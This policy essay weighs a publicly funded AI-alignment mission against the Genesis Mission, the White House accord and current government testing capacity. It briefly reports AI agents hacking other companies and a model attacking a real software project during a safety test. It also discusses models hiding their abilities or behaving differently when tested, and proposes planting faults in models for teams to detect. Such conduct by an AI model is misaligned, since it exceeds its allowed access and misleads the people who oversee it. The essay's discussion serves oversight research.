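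Trying a variety of approaches is still useful when nobody knows the right definition of alignment, as long as there is some way to drop the bad ones. A mission could set shared tests that don't depend on one definition. For example, one group could secretly train a fault into a model and others could try to find it. That wouldn't settle what alignment is, but it would show which methods miss a fault that everyone agrees is there.

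### What extra staff can't speed up

Some steps have to wait for others. A team can't test a theory before someone has thought of it, and can't study how a model behaves after a long training run until the run has finished. Suppose a research programme would take the present staff ten years, and 30% of it has to happen in sequence. With *n* times the staff, the time needed is

3 + 7/*n* years.

Ten times the staff would finish in 3.7 years. Increasing that to a hundred times would save less than eight months, bringing the total to just under 3.1 years. No number of people could finish in under three years.

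| Share that must happen in sequence | Twice the staff | 10 times | 100 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 1 year |
| 30% | 6.5 years | 3.7 years | 3.1 years | 3 years |
| 60% | 8 years | 6.4 years | 6.0 years | 6 years |

These figures are generous because they assume that new staff are as good as the old, need no training, and never duplicate each other's work, and that somebody knows what the ten years of work consists of. Nobody has measured how much of alignment research has to be done in sequence, but if the important part is a few ideas that build on each other, the bottom row may be the most accurate.

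By the same formula, at 30%, doubling the staff saves 3.5 years, more than the further increase from twice the staff to ten times saves. A mission can get most of the benefit without reaching the scale of the Manhattan Project, and one that waited two years for a budget of that size could lose much of the time it gained.

### How far AI could move before a mission opens

METR's doubling time of 3.6 months comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). It is the doubling time for models' time horizons on largely software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

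Two years is a plausible time for a mission to get going, since even Resolution, with its grant agreed, plans to take up to two years to reach 40 to 80 staff. Over that period the trend would give

2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100 times.

Twenty-seven hours would become 2,700, or about 16 months of full-time work. So if a mission designed its programme around today's models, models would be able to take on a whole research project by the time it opened.

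That estimate assumes the doubling time stays the same, which would require a continued supply of chips, money and new methods. If the doubling time lengthened to six months, the growth would be 16-fold, and at a year it would be fourfold. The estimate also assumes that progress on software tasks with checkable answers carries over to other work. METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the size of that improvement is harder to measure.

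Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for some jobs. A researcher can throw away a failed experiment, but a model that guards a data centre needs to be right nearly every time. If a model with a 27-hour horizon were equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, it would complete tasks of about 9 hours with 80% reliability, but only 23 minutes with 99%. Real failures aren't spread that evenly, so these figures are only a rough guide.

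Forecasts for the next few years differ a lot. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published the same month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produced AI better than any human expert before 2029.

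These dates can be set against the ten-year programme. If the present staff started now and got no help, they would finish at the end of 2036, in time for Erdil's median but far too late for Patel. Now suppose a mission takes two years to set up while they carry on working. Eight years of work would remain at the end of 2028, and ten times the staff could do it in

2.4 + 5.6/10 ≈ 3 years,

finishing around the end of 2031. That is still too late for Patel, and Erdil's date didn't require it. In this example the mission makes the difference only if the deadline falls between 2032 and 2036.

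The ten-year figure is invented, so the exact dates mean little. But any such programme has a window like this, and nobody knows whether the real deadline falls inside it. That uncertainty is a fair reason to pay for a mission as insurance. It is also a reason to ask for useful results along the way, since an incomplete method for detecting deception might still catch some deceptive models. The plans for delaying AI deserve serious attention for the same reason, because they would move the deadline.

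### Could AI do the research?

AI could shorten the steps that people have to do in sequence. If a model does the reasoning ten times as fast as a person, three years of it would take under four months. Training runs and long experiments wouldn't speed up as much. If half of the three years were spent waiting for them, and that wait didn't get shorter, the work would still take more than a year and a half.

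OpenAI has published the best figures on how much research AI already does. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

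Taken at face value, these figures suggest that OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks of about three hours. METR's figure for public models is up to 27 hours, nine times as long. The two aren't directly comparable, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and METR's tasks come with clear instructions and checkable answers. But Kapoor and colleagues would expect a gap in this direction. If real research followed the same trend as METR's tasks, a ninefold gap would mean a delay of about 11 months.

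Alignment research is probably further behind than OpenAI's average, since much of the work is deciding what to measure, but a mission would still be foolish to plan for human staff alone. Resolution is betting that theory will make automated results easier to check.

This is also where money could help most quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Giving 3,000 safety researchers as much would cost $1.8 billion a year, which is nearly as much as all 13 funders expect to give in 2026 but less than 2% of the budget of a $130 billion mission.

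AI that helps safety researchers also helps capability researchers. If it made both kinds of research ten times as fast, safety researchers would do ten times as much each month, but the next dangerous model would arrive in a tenth of the time, so they would have done no more by the day it appeared. Safety would gain only if it got a larger share of the work.

In Gan's starting scenario, a company gives 5% of its compute to safety and 50% to capability research, a ratio of 1 to 10. Moving 10 points of compute from customers to safety would raise the ratio to 3 to 10. Taking the same 10 points from capability research would raise it to 3.75 to 10, because it would also slow progress towards the next model.

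In Gan's full model, whether to take compute for alignment from customers or from capability research depends on how much customers would gain once development finishes, because they also lose when better models arrive late. Taking it from customers does less harm if they would gain a great deal, but if they would gain less, it is worth taking some from capability research as well. In Gan's baseline, taking compute only from customers, and mostly early on, brings the chance of catastrophe within one percentage point of the lowest that any tested rule achieved. That might change if alignment requires a long series of steps that must be done in order, since extra time would then help more than extra compute.

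### Which problems can wait for better AI?

If AI will soon be a much better researcher than any person, it is tempting to leave the hard problems to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, argues that this works for some problems and fails for others. The argument has four steps:

1. AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, from about 2.5 times more computing for running models and a tenfold improvement in efficiency. Human research effort grows by about 4%.
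2. Once the two are roughly equal, total research will therefore accelerate sharply, and could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.
3. That progress will bring a run of decisions that are hard to reverse, about new weapons, AI-run autocracies, the rights of digital beings and who owns resources in space.
4. Aligned superintelligence could help with many of them, but some will arrive before it does, and some solutions are possible only beforehand.

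People and institutions wouldn't speed up along with the technology. If events had moved ten times faster, the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People would have had as little time to respond as if events moved at their usual speed but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The first two steps are the most open to doubt. Efficiency gains of tenfold a year may not last, and experiments in medicine or particle physics take time no matter how many AIs design them, as the paper acknowledges. But the argument doesn't depend on the full 25-fold increase. If efficiency stopped improving and only computing power grew, AI research effort would still rise 2.5-fold a year.

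The fourth step matters most for a mission, and agreements to share power illustrate it best. Suppose two countries each value total control of superintelligence at 100, an equal share at 80, and no control at 0, because half of an enormous prize is nearly as good as all of it. While each has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 50, so both prefer to share. If one becomes more than 80% likely to win, racing is worth more than 80 to it, so it no longer prefers to share. A brilliant AI negotiator that arrived after that point could do little to secure an agreement.

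The argument is incomplete, because the country that pulls ahead in this example has the same reason to break an agreement as it would have had to refuse one. Signing early therefore helps only if the weaker side can still enforce the deal later, so the shared control of chips and data centres that other writers propose can't wait either.

Other problems can be sorted by asking whether trustworthy AI will arrive before the decision does, and whether waiting closes off the best answers.

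| Problem | Can it be left to later AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding most new medicines | Largely | Delay costs lives, but the option remains |
| Defence against new biological weapons | Only in part | AI may help an attacker before anyone trusts AI to run the defence |
| Reforming slow courts and agencies | No | People have to pass the laws and learn the new procedures |
| Ownership of resources in space | The details can | A short agreement is easier before anyone can make a claim |
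| Aligning the first AI that does alignment research | No | Its own advice is what people need to check |
| Aligning the AIs that come after it | Perhaps | It depends on whether the first one was trustworthy |

On this view, people need to solve alignment well enough to trust an AI that is about as good as they are at research. That AI could then do most of the much larger job of aligning superintelligence. A mission that starts soon might be able to finish the smaller first job, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that nobody has done so yet.

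Preparation for better AI should itself start early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building tools for forecasting and negotiation before a crisis, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. Without that rule change, a ministry that takes 18 months to approve new software would get its AI adviser after five more doublings.

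## Could governments run such a mission?

A government can start a large AI mission in well under two years. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. Eight months later, the White House announced that more than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it, and the Energy Department chose its first 278 research projects. But Genesis is meant to speed up science with AI, which it could do without making AI any safer.

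### What the Genesis Mission pays for

The Genesis Mission's stated aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs the work at the Energy Department, according to the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. The Institute for Law & AI points out that Trump's order gave specific tasks only to the Energy Department, so wider cooperation probably depends on Congress adding or moving money.

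The 278 projects account for about 6% of the $5 billion often quoted alongside them. They come from a $293 million call for applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest will receive $60 million over three years to make nuclear power faster to build and cheaper to run. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department received more than 5,000 applications, so it accepted about one in twenty.

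In October the Department of Energy announced 12 larger awards, worth $159 million, and six smaller ones, and reported a first-year total of 297 projects. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists projects including a computer model of an experimental fusion machine and faster design of chips for use in space.

Other agencies supply much of the rest. *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026) reports $380 million from the National Science Foundation for 20 automated laboratories, and more than $1.5 billion over two years from the Pentagon. Little of this seems to be new money. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the $5 billion will come from existing agencies, while total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027.

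*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, traces most of the original research challenges to work the national laboratories were already doing, which helps explain how Genesis started so quickly. A safety mission would have much less existing work to redirect, so it would probably take longer to start. The Biden administration also proposed a large AI-for-science programme, but it never got past planning.

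The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* now lists 33 official challenges. None has a title about making AI itself safe, though two could help with it. In one, the Department of Homeland Security and its partners would develop ways to use AI agents and mathematical tools to verify what software will do under all conditions. That could help people check code written by AI, but it wouldn't explain the behaviour of the model that wrote it. The other would combine satellite images, environmental sensors and intelligence to find secret nuclear weapons programmes. Inspectors searching for hidden data centres would need a similar system.

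Individual projects may include other safety work, but it would be a by-product. Several of the Genesis challenges would also speed up the design of nuclear and other weapons, which would make it hard to persuade China that Genesis was a safety project.

### Why the goals multiplied

Genesis had 26 challenges when IFP wrote its assessment. IFP advised the Energy Department to choose a handful with measurable results, noting that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26." The list instead grew to 33 as more agencies joined.

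IFP had predicted that the list would be difficult to cut because each national laboratory works on different problems. Dropping a challenge takes money from a particular laboratory, and members of Congress object when their state loses funding. In July the Energy Department advertised that applications to the mission had come from all 50 states.

A safety mission would face the same pressure to fund loosely related work. If Congress voted $10 billion for AI safety, laboratories across the country would present their existing work on cybersecurity or reliable software as safety research. Some of it would be useful, but the mission's director would have trouble refusing to fund the rest.

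### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

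The companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems were working as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their AI from breaking into other people's computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their agents had hacked other companies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

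Reuters reported the first deadlines on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

As Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor reported that a company couldn't tell whether its newest model was hiding its abilities, the company could still release the model and hire a different auditor the next year. The accord gives officials no power to stop the release.

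Nobody has solved the auditor's problem yet, so even a company that kept every promise would lack a solution. A public mission could fund the research and require companies to open their models to the researchers. The accord provides no public money, no government researchers and no shared goal that anyone could say had been met.

The agreement's advantage is speed, since six rival companies accepted the same terms at once. Its text leaves room for later "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start". Trump has also said he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety, but without its own technical staff, the board would depend heavily on what the companies told it.

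### Does the government have the experts?

The main American body for testing AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. According to the consultancy EY, the administration announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers had agreed to give the centre access to new models before release. The centre's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job (Collins 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

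Fall gave no public reason for resigning, and one resignation is weak evidence about a whole government. But the centre lost its head less than three months after it gained access to the models it was supposed to test. In October, the Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately. Members of Congress had already attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in August (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026).

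The most sensitive testing has meanwhile gone to the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, set up a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers who take part give the government up to 30 days of access to any model that exceeds a secret threshold, before they release it to selected "trusted partners" such as infrastructure companies.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outside expert can catch a mistake. The government has also published no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a company it turned down couldn't tell whether the decision was fair.

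The best evidence that a government can do better comes from Britain, which created what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million. By 2025 the institute reported an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. A peak year on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost $130 billion, more than a thousand times that budget.

The institute also gets access that an ordinary customer probably wouldn't get. In July 2026, it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the usual cyber safeguards off. It obtained such access by agreement, without a law compelling companies to cooperate. It has also brought in outside academics through the Alignment Project.

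But the institute depends on companies continuing to agree, and it loses staff. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, left with several colleagues to found Resolution, whose $160 million grant is larger than the institute's annual budget. The institute also caused the kind of incident it was studying when the model attacked a real software project during the Mythos 5 test. It reported no harm, but any public mission could cause a similar incident.

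The institute's example shows that a small, skilled public body can test the newest models within a few years of opening. It is much less certain that a government could do the same with a hundred or a thousand times the budget, because the institute was small enough to be selective about whom it hired.

### Would companies hand over their models?

Anthropic has reason to hesitate. It asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

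Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

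The government's concern is reasonable up to a point, because an army can't rely on a system that its supplier might change or withdraw during a war. But the same argument would worry any company if a public mission asked for its model's weights. Once officials had the weights, they could run the model without the company, which could no longer enforce limits on its use. The company would want the government to agree to those limits in writing first, which the Pentagon refused to do for Anthropic.

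It also matters which officials receive the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so under the June order Anthropic would submit new models to the department that designated it a risk. A civilian agency would be easier to trust, particularly if the law allowed it to use the models only for safety research and barred it from passing them on.

Anthropic still cooperates with the government, though. It signed the White House accord four days after losing its appeal. It is also one of at least 24 organisations that have signed agreements with the Energy Department to support Genesis, according to IFP. Members are supposed to contribute computing power, AI services or expertise in return for access to government data and facilities. These terms don't require a company to give up control of its best model. A safety mission could probably get companies to join on similar terms, but getting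 their model weights without compulsion would be much harder.

A government could compel the handover of model weights, but the researchers who understand them could resign. Outside scientists also have reasons to be wary of federal money. Kovac reports that nearly $1 billion of National Science Foundation grants was held up in July, and that a proposed rule would let political appointees choose which research to fund. Thousands of scientists have criticised the rule. Kratsios defended it as a way to get more groundbreaking research and said the foundation's awards would remain merit-based. Even so, a researcher who expected to find a government-backed model unsafe might prefer a grant from a funder that the finding wouldn't embarrass.

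### The elections and the United Nations

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and expects hearings and subpoenas on it. Committees can subpoena documents that a company wouldn't volunteer, without needing the President's consent.

A new mission is harder, because Trump could veto the law creating it. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. It finds little sign that AI decided votes outside some local contests, although the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those supporting safety did well.

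Public opinion would help a mission's supporters up to a point. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Neither figure measures support for a government-run project, and people who want to slow AI development might well oppose a mission to build AI.

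Timing is another difficulty. If Congress passed a law in mid-2027 and the mission started as quickly as Genesis did, the mission would have done less than a year of research when Trump's term ended in January 2029. A slower start could leave almost all the research to the next president. Apollo survived changes of president, but it had a deadline everyone could understand and rockets voters could watch. A team checking whether models behave differently during tests would have less to show the public.

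International efforts are at an earlier stage. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue it.

A year might be long enough to agree on general principles, but climate negotiations suggest that binding rules can take much longer. Countries adopted the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992 but didn't agree on binding emissions limits until 1997, and those limits took effect only in 2005. A framework for AI could name a body to oversee companies and countries, but the Secretary-General can't order governments to give that body the money, inspectors and access it would need.

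### What would make a mission credible

Advocates of a public mission mostly want the government to have more power and a clearer plan, while critics mostly ask for narrower goals, better staff and protection against abuse.

| Condition | Who asks for it | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to make companies take part | Hammond | The accord and the testing agreements are voluntary |
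| A plan that shows companies and countries why joining benefits them | Brundage | Genesis offers companies data and facilities, but for a different goal |
| A few goals with measurable results | IFP | Genesis has 33 challenges, and only some have numerical targets |
| Money that Congress has approved for the purpose | IFP | Genesis relies mostly on existing budgets |
| Expert staff inside government | Federal News Network | The American testing centre lost its head after three months |
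| Testers independent of the developers and of the officials who set the standard | Federation of American Scientists | The NSA's director does both jobs, and companies will hire their own auditors under the accord |
| Limits on what officials may do with their powers | Winter and Bullock | Anthropic is still challenging the Pentagon in court |

Several of these conditions work better together. A company would object less to a law requiring it to open its model if the law also strictly limited what officials could do with the model. A company that distrusted the Pentagon would also be more likely to believe results from independent testers.

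The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the government use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess AI developers. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess. The government would still make the final decision. This would take extra time and money, but the federation thinks both are manageable. However, the centres depend on government funding, so they would be better at catching a developer's mistakes than at resisting pressure from officials.

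IFP also suggests how to narrow the goals without setting states against each other. The Energy Department would let existing grants continue and let every national laboratory compete for work on the chosen goals. This approach could also suit a safety mission.

Results are harder to measure for a safety mission than for most of Genesis. One Genesis challenge aims to build nuclear reactors twice as fast and cut their running costs by more than half, and anyone can check whether it succeeds. A safety mission could run tests in which one team hides faults in models and others look for them, then report to Congress each year what share of the faults they found.
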